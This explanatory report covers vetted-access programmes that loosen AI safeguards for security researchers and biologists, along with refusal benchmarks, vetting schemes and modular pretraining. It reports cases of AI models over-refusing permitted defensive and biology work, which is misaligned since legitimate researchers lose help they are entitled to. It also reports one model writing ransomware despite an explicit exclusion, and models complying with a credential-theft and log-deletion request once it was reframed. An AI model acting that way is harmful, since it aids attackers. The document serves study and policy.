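By late May, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, also reports 6,202 such flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects. By October, Reuters had reported in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found another 5,500. More than 33,000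 have been rated high or critical so far.

Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger, because it surveyed only a limited number of partners. This estimate extrapolates from organisations that may not be typical. After five months, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, compared the public claims with the public record. It agreed that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws, but found many discrepancies in the published data, which covered only a small fraction of the findings.

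The October figures don't include how many of the 129,000 flaws have been fixed. That number is more important, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that a partner has found but not repaired. In June, Anthropic named verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. When it launched a wider effort for infrastructure and open-source software in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

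Some indirect evidence suggests that flaws are being repaired. In an early update on the project, Anthropic noted that the latest Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard for its own open-source work, which separates the model's unconfirmed findings from reports sent to the software's maintainers. The dashboard's true-positive rate needs careful reading because it includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers have decided not to fix.

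OpenAI reports fewer flaws, but a few of the repairs can be traced. Its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine to escape one of its protective layers. Google fixed one of them, catalogued as CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also reports more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges. It was still working on disclosure and repairs when it announced them. With GPT-6 Cyber, it found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and Bot Mutiny reports that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards.

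These totals are good evidence that strong models help defenders, but weaker evidence for exceptions to refusals. Glasswing partners got both a better model than the public had and fewer blocks, and nobody has published a comparison that separates the two effects. Much of the searching for flaws might not need an exception today, since the public Fable 5.1 allows it in source code. The argument for exceptions is stronger at the next step, when a team has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will give it priority. OpenAI offers one example of this kind, a testimonial it chose from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps. He credits GPT-5.6-Cyber with finishing work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved in weeks of intermittent effort, partly because it reasoned better about exploits and partly because it made fewer unnecessary refusals.

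### Defenders who were blocked

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models before the August changes. Security researchers told OpenAI that even GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model it had made for vetted users, kept refusing them, which fits its score of 57.3%.

Sebastian van de Meer, who runs a German technology blog, was coding with Opus 5.5 in September when a classifier flagged his work as cyber-related and the older Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text the user has never seen can therefore trigger a block. Van de Meer applied to the original programme and got through the process the same day.

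KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes another developer, who gave up on Claude partway through a security analysis. He asked Claude Code to look for simple security holes in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work and Claude referred him to the exceptions programme. He finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, hosted in the EU. His blog post got over 500 points on the forum Hacker News in November. As KIberblick points out, this is a single case, and the developer didn't name the Claude model involved.

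The case is still awkward for Anthropic, because its usage policy permits security research on a person's own systems and its public models are meant to allow this kind of search. The developer seems to have been blocked by mistake while doing work that needed no exception. If so, the remedy is a more accurate classifier, because sending every false alarm to a vetting programme would mean collecting identity documents from people who only wanted their code reviewed. The block also didn't prevent the work, since the developer switched models. An attacker with a similarly easy task could do the same, so blocks on simple requests probably hinder defenders more than attackers.

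### Wide access or slow widening

OpenAI made "Democratizing cyber defense" the first of five pillars in its cybersecurity action plan. In February and again in August, it argued that capable models from many developers would soon be available, some with published weights, and that defenders had less and less time to prepare. On this view, a company should approve as many defenders as it can check, using proof of identity, secure accounts and signed commitments to lawful use.

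Anthropic started from a similar forecast. In June it expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need access to the best tools, but believed no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. It therefore gave access first to the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people.

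*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced Google's Fairwind Program in September as limited access for governments and trusted partners. On 1 October, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google was giving Fairwind members its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, first. Members received it without cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). As in early Glasswing, a small group got both the strongest model and the fewest blocks.

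The case for expanding access slowly depends on keeping the approved group small, but people whom Anthropic had never approved reached Mythos Preview anyway. Expanding quickly is justified only if checks can tell defenders from attackers at scale. Starting with the biggest organisations protects the most users per approval, but it leaves out many of the people who most need the help. Microsoft and Google have large security teams, while a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software may have nobody.

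The two companies' practices no longer match their starting positions very well. An independent researcher with a passport and a phone can now apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 with some of its cyber blocks loosened, and can expect an answer in about two days. The same person can get Daybreak Blue from OpenAI, but will face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and can't apply for the tier that reduces them. Anthropic's published entry conditions are also more objective. OpenAI considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which leaves much to the reviewer's judgement.

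## Fewer refusals for vetted biologists

A virologist working alone has fewer options than a security researcher working alone. OpenAI accepts applications for biology access only from organisations and laboratories, and in late August Anthropic had only begun to enrol biologists for its strongest models.

### Why biology is the harder case

A dangerous finding in biology can stay dangerous long after the project that produced it has ended. When someone finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can send every user a fix, and the exploit then works only against old copies. If someone finds a way to make a virus spread more easily, the closest equivalent to that fix is a vaccine, which takes far longer to develop, if researchers can make one at all. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which was then spreading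 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, had no licensed vaccine.

The harm from a pathogen may also be impossible to undo. A company can often restore its systems from backups after a ransomware attack, but a pathogen copies itself and kills people. This difference is partly one of degree, because an attack on a hospital's computers can also kill people.

Consent is also less useful for vetting biologists than for vetting penetration testers. A penetration tester can produce a letter from the network's owner, which mostly establishes that the work is legitimate. A laboratory can approve an experiment on its own samples, but it can't consent for everyone an escaped pathogen might infect. Reviewers therefore have to judge the purpose of a biologist's work and how safely the laboratory will do it.

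In biology, checking a model's output may not reveal much about whether it is dangerous. A security engineer can run an exploit against an isolated copy of the target to see whether it works, but *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that no current software can reliably predict whether a newly designed protein would be toxic or help cause disease. Comparing the design with known pathogens catches copies of them but misses anything really new. The paper concludes that developers should focus more on who is asking.

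### Which questions to open, and to whom

A developer that makes exceptions for biologists first has to decide which questions the exceptions cover. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, propose a dividing line in *BioTIER* and test how well models follow it. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review.

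Models should refuse to answer 249 of the questions for anyone, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. These cover subjects such as obtaining live dangerous pathogens and evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Another 149 concern dual-use research, including general methods for engineering viruses and for passaging them (growing them through a series of cells or animals). Models should refuse to answer these for the public but answer them for verified researchers. Models should answer the last 144 for anyone. Some are ordinary biology, while others are deliberately close to what models should refuse, asking for well-known or high-level facts about risky subjects.

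The team would make an exception to the rule of refusing everyone by letting specially vetted biosecurity experts ask the catastrophic questions, to measure what a model can still do after its developer has added safeguards. Similarly, OpenAI switched off the biological filters on GPT-5.6 Sol so that SecureBio could test it before release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

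Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times, each time in a single message with no attempt at a jailbreak. Three other models voted on whether each reply contained the requested information. An answer surrounded by warnings still counted as an answer, and a block by the developer's filters counted as a refusal.

On the 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the public, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored best among models with published weights, refusing 47.1%. Some scores changed a lot within weeks. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% in May to 52.3% in July, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose 28 points to 73.5%, as Google's outer filters came to account for almost all of its refusals.

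Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's strictest models. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the harmless questions they refused were mostly borderline. The strictest models also answered some questions they should have refused. For each of the four strictest, more than 40% of those questions were on the same subject in the catastrophic set. The team doesn't name this subject, for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

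These scores describe public access only, and they combine the dual-use questions with the catastrophic ones. A public model that refuses all 398 questions gets a perfect score, but a version for approved virologists should answer 149 of them. A developer could use the benchmark's labels to test such a version separately, which would show whether removing the dual-use refusals had also weakened refusals of the catastrophic questions. This could happen, because the extra training for Claude Gov also changed behaviours Anthropic had not meant to change. Other developers have started using the benchmark, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also applies it only to the policy for general users.

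BioTIER also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or would help anyone in a laboratory. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 didn't help novices to a statistically significant degree overall with laboratory work relevant to virology, though there were signs that they helped with individual steps. Many participants in both groups failed to complete the work, so the trial could have missed a real effect. Today's models are also much stronger.

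### OpenAI's mainline models and GPT-Rosalind

As in security, OpenAI offers fewer blocks on its ordinary models and a separate model trained to refuse less. An organisation that wants fewer blocks on the ordinary models can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant has to verify their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and the research has to fit the organisation's mission. Permitted work can include developing vaccines and diagnostics, analysing genomes, biosafety research and supervised teaching, but only if the organisation described it in its approved application.

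Under the contract, the customer is responsible for much of the supervision. On the form, it attests that it has ways to report misconduct, basic controls against insiders, and a named person who oversees staff use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, and a customer that breaks the terms generally has to cover what OpenAI owes to third parties as a result.

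This form seems to be newer than OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They apply through their account representative. OpenAI says that after approval, its models may give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but its safeguards still block help with weapons and other acute risks. BioTIER makes a similar distinction between its dual-use and catastrophic questions.

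OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, the separate model, in April for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen and Moderna among the companies OpenAI was working with. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), from June, OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and runs no automated monitor that blocks unsafe answers in real time. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI uses classifiers and, where available, specialist reviewers to look for misuse after the model has answered.

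It is odd to give up real-time blocking in the field where harm is hardest to reverse. OpenAI calls the vetting and deployment controls its primary safeguard, so wrongly approving someone matters more than it would if a classifier were still running. But real-time blocking would probably stop some of the work these customers are paying for, because the classifiers can't distinguish a vaccine project from an attack that uses the same methods.

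For someone planning an attack, Rosalind's main attraction would probably be that it refuses less, rather than its special training. OpenAI did not train version 5.5 of Rosalind specifically on virology or on creating biological threats, and on tests of those subjects it did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing power per answer. Its advantage is in more general laboratory work. It scored 63.2% on a test of troubleshooting and improving real laboratory protocols, against 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

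In September OpenAI opened Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It gives access to the 5.5 model, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. Discovery customers need another review to move to Research.

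Someone authorised to represent the organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before OpenAI activates the model. A laboratory at an American university can apply through its principal investigator under a separate academic plan, which doesn't let the lab's own software call the model. One lab's approval doesn't extend to other labs at the same university. Customers can't share their access with outsiders or build Rosalind into a product for them.

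Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI announced in May, extends this access to people working against outbreaks. OpenAI sponsors vetted outside developers who build tools for early detection, screening and modelling how diseases spread. Selected American agencies and allied partners can also use the model for work such as planning outbreak responses and developing medical countermeasures, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Buntz reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using it to design and evaluate countermeasures, and that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, is using it to develop vaccines faster, including for the Ebola outbreak.

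### Anthropic's exemptions

Anthropic has exempted some customers from its biological classifiers since at least May 2025. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff vetted these customers by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. Anthropic's rules required that the controls on exempt users together provide as much assurance as the safeguards they replaced. But the public version of the report has only a few sentences about the vetting, so outsiders can't judge whether the company met that standard.

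Anthropic considered that an attacker might exploit an exemption by getting approved or by stealing an approved customer's API key. It thought both unlikely, because it monitored exempt customers' use, set security requirements for them and paid outside firms to look for leaked keys for sale, particularly those from exempt organisations. Neither scenario covers the company's own mistake, which left contractors' chats without biological classifiers for eleven months.

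The exemptions were still available this summer. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered scientists credits for Opus and other models the company had approved for biology, and said applicants whose projects might trigger the classifiers could be eligible for exemptions.

Biologists have had a harder time getting Anthropic's newer, stronger models. Fable 5 came out in June with a classifier that blocked biology very broadly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from inside and outside experts, to let more harmless questions through. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that after this change Fable 5 still redirected dual-use work such as virology, toxicology and molecular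 design to the weaker Opus 5, so it wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development.

The planned solution is vetted access. In late August, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was setting up a programme with the US government to let life scientists use Mythos-class models. It had enrolled its first participants and expected to increase access soon. In the meantime, biologists and chemists were to keep using Opus. Anthropic also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude seats, but biologists still needed permission to use the best model for their work.

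### Matching the checks to the tool

Some of the most worrying biological AI tools are specialised models rather than chatbots. They learn from biological data and predict, for example, how a protein folds or which changes to a virus would help it evade immunity. Many come from universities, which can't easily afford a vetting department. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose rules for these tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, after interviews and a workshop with specialists.

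They assign each tool one of four risk levels and match the checks on users to that level. The checks also depend on whether people download the whole model or use it on the developer's servers.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
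| Low | Broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs versions of one common gene-therapy virus that can evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Learns from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new experimental data on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

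A user needs a working email address or phone number and a plausible affiliation to count as identifiable and legitimate. Someone who has to give a reason must also pass a stronger identity check, perhaps with a government ID or a video call, and show some connection to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer might check the grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. DNA manufacturers often ask for more before filling a high-risk order, including signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello assume that the tool is only software, and they would consider more oversight for one that controls laboratory equipment.

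Keeping a tool on the developer's servers lowers the required check by one step because the developer can see how people use the tool, and users can't remove its safeguards. It also widens access to people who lack powerful computers or the skill to run the model themselves.

The scheme depends on accurate risk ratings. A proper assessment needs people who understand how weapons programmes work, and many developers have no access to them. As a substitute, Carter and Butchello list ways each type of tool might help an attacker, along with factors that raise the risk, such as new experimental data or the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature. Developers would often be rating their own tools, and a low rating would mean less work and more users for them.

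OpenAI already asks for more than this framework would. If Rosalind were a high-risk tool, the framework would let a scientist with a confirmed identity and a good reason use it on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also reviews the customer's research governance and security, and requires the customer to control insider risk.

### Making institutions answer for their researchers

Feldman and colleagues borrow their scheme from banking. Banks must identify their customers and then monitor their transactions, because someone with a genuine passport may still launder money. The scheme's three layers of checks all apply to the same user, although the paper calls them tiers.

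A biologist first applies through a university, company or hospital, which confirms who they are and what they plan to do. The developer decides which institutions to trust, can demand more from them for riskier tools, and turns away anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has a conviction for a biological weapons offence. The American rules for handling especially dangerous pathogens already divide the work in a similar way. The government assesses the people and sets the rules, while registered institutions control daily access.

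Next, software compares each sequence the tool produces with known pathogens and checks for hazardous functions. A match can put the output on hold until a person has reviewed it against the researcher's stated project. Someone developing a flu vaccine has a good reason to generate proteins that resemble those of the flu virus, but a user who claimed to be studying mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, would face a closer review for doing so.

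The third layer looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flagged designs or work that has drifted from its stated purpose. Several weak signals together can trigger a review, but a person must decide before anyone loses access. An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse the tools could lose access for all its researchers. Developers would share lists of those they had excluded, so that someone banned by one couldn't move to another.

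Feldman and colleagues rely on the kind of screening they criticise as unreliable. They respond that a reviewer can still use an imperfect match to decide where to look, as long as the match alone doesn't decide the case. That works for known pathogens, but the screening may miss a truly new design. Checking sequences is also of little use for a chatbot like Claude, because the dangerous answer may be plain-English advice about why an experiment failed. Vouching and long-term monitoring would be easier to apply to chatbots.

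The paper concedes that a state could set up a front institution, that a patient insider might stay below the thresholds, and that the scheme can't control a model whose weights anyone can download. It also leaves each developer to handle appeals, which is a serious omission because a shared list could cut a scientist off from most of the field's tools.

### Who gets left out

Institutional vouching favours people who already have an institution's backing. Carter and Butchello accept that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A small laboratory may do excellent work without a biosafety committee or a department that can write an insider-risk policy. OpenAI's academic plan for Rosalind is open only to laboratories at American universities, so laboratories elsewhere have to apply as organisations with an enterprise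 or business agreement. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees also pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could lose them funding or lead to intimidation.

Feldman and colleagues reply that institutions could sponsor visiting scholars and independent researchers, vetting them and taking responsibility for what they do. They also think people outside research institutions rarely need tools that could help design a pandemic pathogen, because a design has little practical use without a laboratory to test it. This argument is persuasive for the most dangerous tools, but less so for a model that helps with ordinary data analysis.

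Sponsorship is also a limited solution, because a university that sponsors an outsider risks its own access if something goes wrong and may gain nothing if all goes well. Its safest choice is to decline. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, so a researcher with no connections could look suspicious merely because no institution had a reason to help.

Carter and Butchello would instead make the criteria more flexible. A developer could accept a reasonable explanation from someone with no publications or well-known employer, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, not an automated system, to review such cases. Another participant in the project stressed the need for free or cheap access. Flexible criteria seem fairer, but applying them takes staff time, and an impostor can also give a reasonable explanation.

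How much an excluded researcher loses depends on what the public model refuses. If it blocked only BioTIER's dual-use and catastrophic questions, most biologists would seldom need an exception. Fable 5 routes dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model, so many more people need approval, and those without an institution suffer most. More precise classifiers would therefore help independent researchers more than a generous appeals process would.

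People who are turned away can also use a model with published weights, where nobody checks or monitors them. DeepSeek-V3.1, one such model, answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 restricted questions in at least four of ten attempts at each. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

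## What vetting can establish and how narrowly access can be cut

A developer vetting an applicant may want to know who the person is, what organization they belong to, how they plan to use the model and, after approval, how they actually use it. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and a reviewer can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

### Identity, affiliation, intention and conduct

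Identity is the easiest thing to check, because governments already issue passports and licences. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the one-time cost of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user. The check is useful mainly because it leaves a record that investigators can use later, which may deter people who don't want their names on it. Someone can still pass with a forged or borrowed identity, and checking a genuine one won't uncover wrongdoing by a person who has never been caught.

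Evidence of affiliation includes business registrations, employer references and biosafety certificates. It is useful because it comes from a third party whom the reviewer can contact independently. Some of it also shows competence, but a competent applicant may still act in bad faith, and a certified penetration tester who turned to crime would be more dangerous than a novice.

Vetting can't establish what an applicant intends, because no third party holds a record of it. The reviewer judges whether the planned work, as described, is plausible and fits the applicant's employer. Someone who knows the field can invent a plausible plan, and an honest employee may take a bribe a year after approval. The description is still worth collecting, because the developer can compare it with later use.

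Users can lie in the chat about why they are making a dual-use request, so Wybitul would rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as identity checks, institutional affiliations and official certificates. These establish who the user is, but they are only indirect evidence of why the user made the request.

A developer can see how someone uses the model only after approving them, through logs and flagged requests. This is the best evidence of what the person wants from the model, but the developer may not see it until after the harm, and may never see it if it retains no data for that customer.

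In April 2026, a classifier blocked security tester Graham Helton's question about a feature of Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. He applied to Anthropic's original verification programme and a few days later was approved for dual-use security work, with ransomware explicitly excluded. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports that Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for him anyway. This is one person's test of a programme that Anthropic has since redesigned, but it suggests that the vetting roughly established his identity and that nothing enforced the ransomware exclusion.

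### What banks have to do

Helton compares the programme to the know-your-customer checks that banks make. Others had already proposed such checks for AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), for example, called on the US government to require companies that supply computing power for AI to identify their clients.

The American rules in eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs* require banks to monitor customers as well as identify them. Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth for an individual. It must then verify the customer's identity and check the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists. It must also understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to build a risk profile, and monitor the account for suspicious transactions. The bank works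 out what normal activity would look like and watches for departures from it, without having to prove what the customer intends.

Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the bank must then report a transaction of $5,000 or more to the Treasury if it has reason to suspect, for instance, that the money comes from crime, or if the transaction doesn't fit the customer and the bank can't reasonably explain it. It normally has 30 days to file the report, and it must telephone the authorities immediately in urgent cases. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from lawsuits for making one. Federal examiners check that banks comply.

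OpenAI and Anthropic carry out many of the identity checks voluntarily, on terms they set themselves. They don't seem to have a comparable general duty to report suspicious customers or to open their vetting to government examiners. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An incident report may reveal that a safeguard failed, but that is different from reporting a customer for suspicious behaviour.

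A Canadian lawsuit may show whether courts will create a duty to report users to the police. British Columbia and a local school board allege that OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of the Tumbler Ridge school shooter in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. The claims are untested, and no court has applied this duty to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). The case concerns an ordinary account, but a duty to report would matter at least as much for customers whose models have fewer safeguards.

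Banks also have stricter rules about relying on checks done by others. A bank can accept another institution's identity check only if that institution follows the same kind of programme under a federal regulator and certifies this each year. No equivalent regulator supervises how a university vouches for its biologists to an AI company.

The bank regime isn't a model to copy in full, though. In April, FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, proposed refocusing banks' programmes on stopping illicit finance instead of "mere technical compliance". An AI company could collect every document it requires from applicants and still learn little about misuse.

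### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply for vetted access and 20 are malicious. Screening stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. Over the next year, criminals hijack one in every thousand approved accounts.

| Result | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants approved | 20 × 10% | 2 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 9,980 × 5% | 499 |
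| Accounts approved | 9,481 honest + 2 malicious | 9,483 |
| Accounts hijacked in a year | 9,483 × 0.1% | about 9 |

Screening works well here by most standards, but hijacked accounts outnumber malicious approved users by more than four to one. Stopping 95% of malicious applicants instead of 90% would keep out one more person. If the stricter check also doubled the rate of wrongful rejections, it would shut out another 499 honest applicants. Halving the hijacking rate would prevent between four and five break-ins without rejecting any more applicants.

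A rejection is also weak evidence that an applicant is malicious. Of the 517 people turned away, 18 are malicious, or about one in 29. If developers shared the names of everyone they rejected, they would mostly cast suspicion on honest people.

The balance depends on the assumptions. With 100 malicious applicants instead of 20, ten would get in, roughly as many as the hijacked accounts. The counts also don't measure harm. A malicious approved user may work patiently for months, while a hijacker may want only free computing time and may lose the account when its owner notices. But a hijacker acts under someone else's name and so has less reason to fear the identity check.

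Still, the example shows why a developer shouldn't spend all its effort on screening applicants. Phishing-resistant logins and short-lived keys make approved accounts harder to steal, which matters more when one approval gives dozens of staff their own logins. Monitoring can catch both kinds of intruder if it compares an account's activity with its history and stated purpose. If an account approved for checking patches starts probing another company's network, it deserves attention whether its owner lied or had the password stolen. Neither number covers a developer's own mistakes, which have caused some of the actual leaks.

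### Limits by subject, person and time

A developer can also reduce the damage by narrowing each exception. Security programmes already limit access by subject and by user. These limits protect against carelessness as well as crime, since an approved company's sales staff do not need a model that writes exploits.

Wybitul would divide subjects much more finely. Experts would break down work with a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining, growing and purifying it, and rate how often knowledge of each part is used for harm. A classifier would assign each answer to a category, and the system would check whether the user had the credential for it. If not, the system could refuse and name the missing credential. In a borderline case, it could log the exchange more closely and hold the answer for review.

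Wybitul estimates the inconvenience using a crude version in which every question about pathogens requires verification. Based on data about how people use Claude, this would affect only 0.85% of queries. That small share is reassuring for a developer but less so for virologists, since nearly all their work questions would require verification.

Time limits get less attention than subject limits, although they directly reduce the risk of hijacking. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access to AI, suggests revalidating access regularly or ending it when a specific task is finished, such as finding and patching unknown flaws in one piece of software. For riskier models, it would allow use only from secured terminals in controlled buildings. In the invented example, if each approval lasted three months instead of a year, the expected number of hijacked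 accounts would fall from about nine to between two and three. Shorter approvals mean more paperwork, which a large company can handle more easily than a two-person firm, and a team dealing with a break-in can't wait for a renewal.

### Judging what a request would do

Limiting access by subject is crude when harmless and harmful requests share a subject. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which a user asks a model to find common security flaws in a private codebase, to write exploits for those flaws as well, or to then find vulnerable targets on the internet and attack them. All three requests are about cybersecurity, but in the last the model would do almost all the work of an attack.

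The team, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose rating each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could cause
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much it could help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for something similar

A developer then turns the ratings into a rule. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low potential for harm and at least a moderate benefit to defenders. More flexible rules use all five ratings. The framework can separate requests that standard lists of attack techniques treat as identical. For instance, making a program start automatically on a Windows computer is common and fairly easy for antivirus software to detect. Doing the same on a certain Cisco network device is rarer, harder and riskier.

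The raters deliberately ignore what users say about their purpose. Linder and colleagues tested three leading models with a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them, and delete the previous day's activity logs. All three refused the request with one introduction and complied with the same request with another, so an attacker only needs to learn which introduction works.

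This method rates each request separately, so it has trouble with attackers who split a job into small, innocent-looking requests. Experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, and their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request were especially subjective. A developer would need to automate the ratings before using them on live traffic.

A developer also can't tell from a request's content whose computer an exploit is for, so it still needs the outside evidence about the user that Wybitul proposes. It can combine the two approaches by using the content of a request to decide how much verification is needed, and relying on vetting only for the cases that content leaves open. Linder and colleagues suggest something similar, with different refusal rules for different levels of verification. A developer could then let verified defenders find flaws and write exploits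 but not search for targets, instead of treating "cybersecurity" as a single permission.

### Building a model in removable parts

Classifiers are meant to keep dangerous knowledge from reaching users, but they leave it in the model. A more radical option is to give the public a model that lacks the knowledge. The most direct method is data filtering, which means removing, for example, virology papers from the training data. But a developer that wants one model with virology and another without it has to train each separately, which is prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

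Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get the same result from a single training run. The work came from the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and the method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A language model has many layers, each containing a block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds a small extra block, or module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the combined output of these blocks in one layer is:

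output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here *x* is the input, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

During training on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module predict the next word together. Training updates the module's weights on every such batch to reduce the error, but updates the core's weights only some of the time, with a probability of one half in the main experiment. Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects mostly in the module. On ordinary text, the core learns as usual, and one time in five a random module also runs and learns, so that the model works well with modules on or off. After training, the developer can delete the virology module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for an approved laboratory.

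The model in the main experiment had 800 million parameters, or individual weights. Its training data consisted of about 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

The researchers compared each model with an ordinary model trained on everything. They measured the model's error at predicting text on a subject, then found how far through its training the ordinary model had reached the same error. A score of 1 means the model matched the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matched the ordinary model halfway through training.

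With a module off, GRAM predicted text on that module's subject about as badly as a model never trained on it. Its performance stayed close to the ordinary model's on general text and on the special subjects whose modules were on. Producing five versions took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and virology performance held steady when all four were on.

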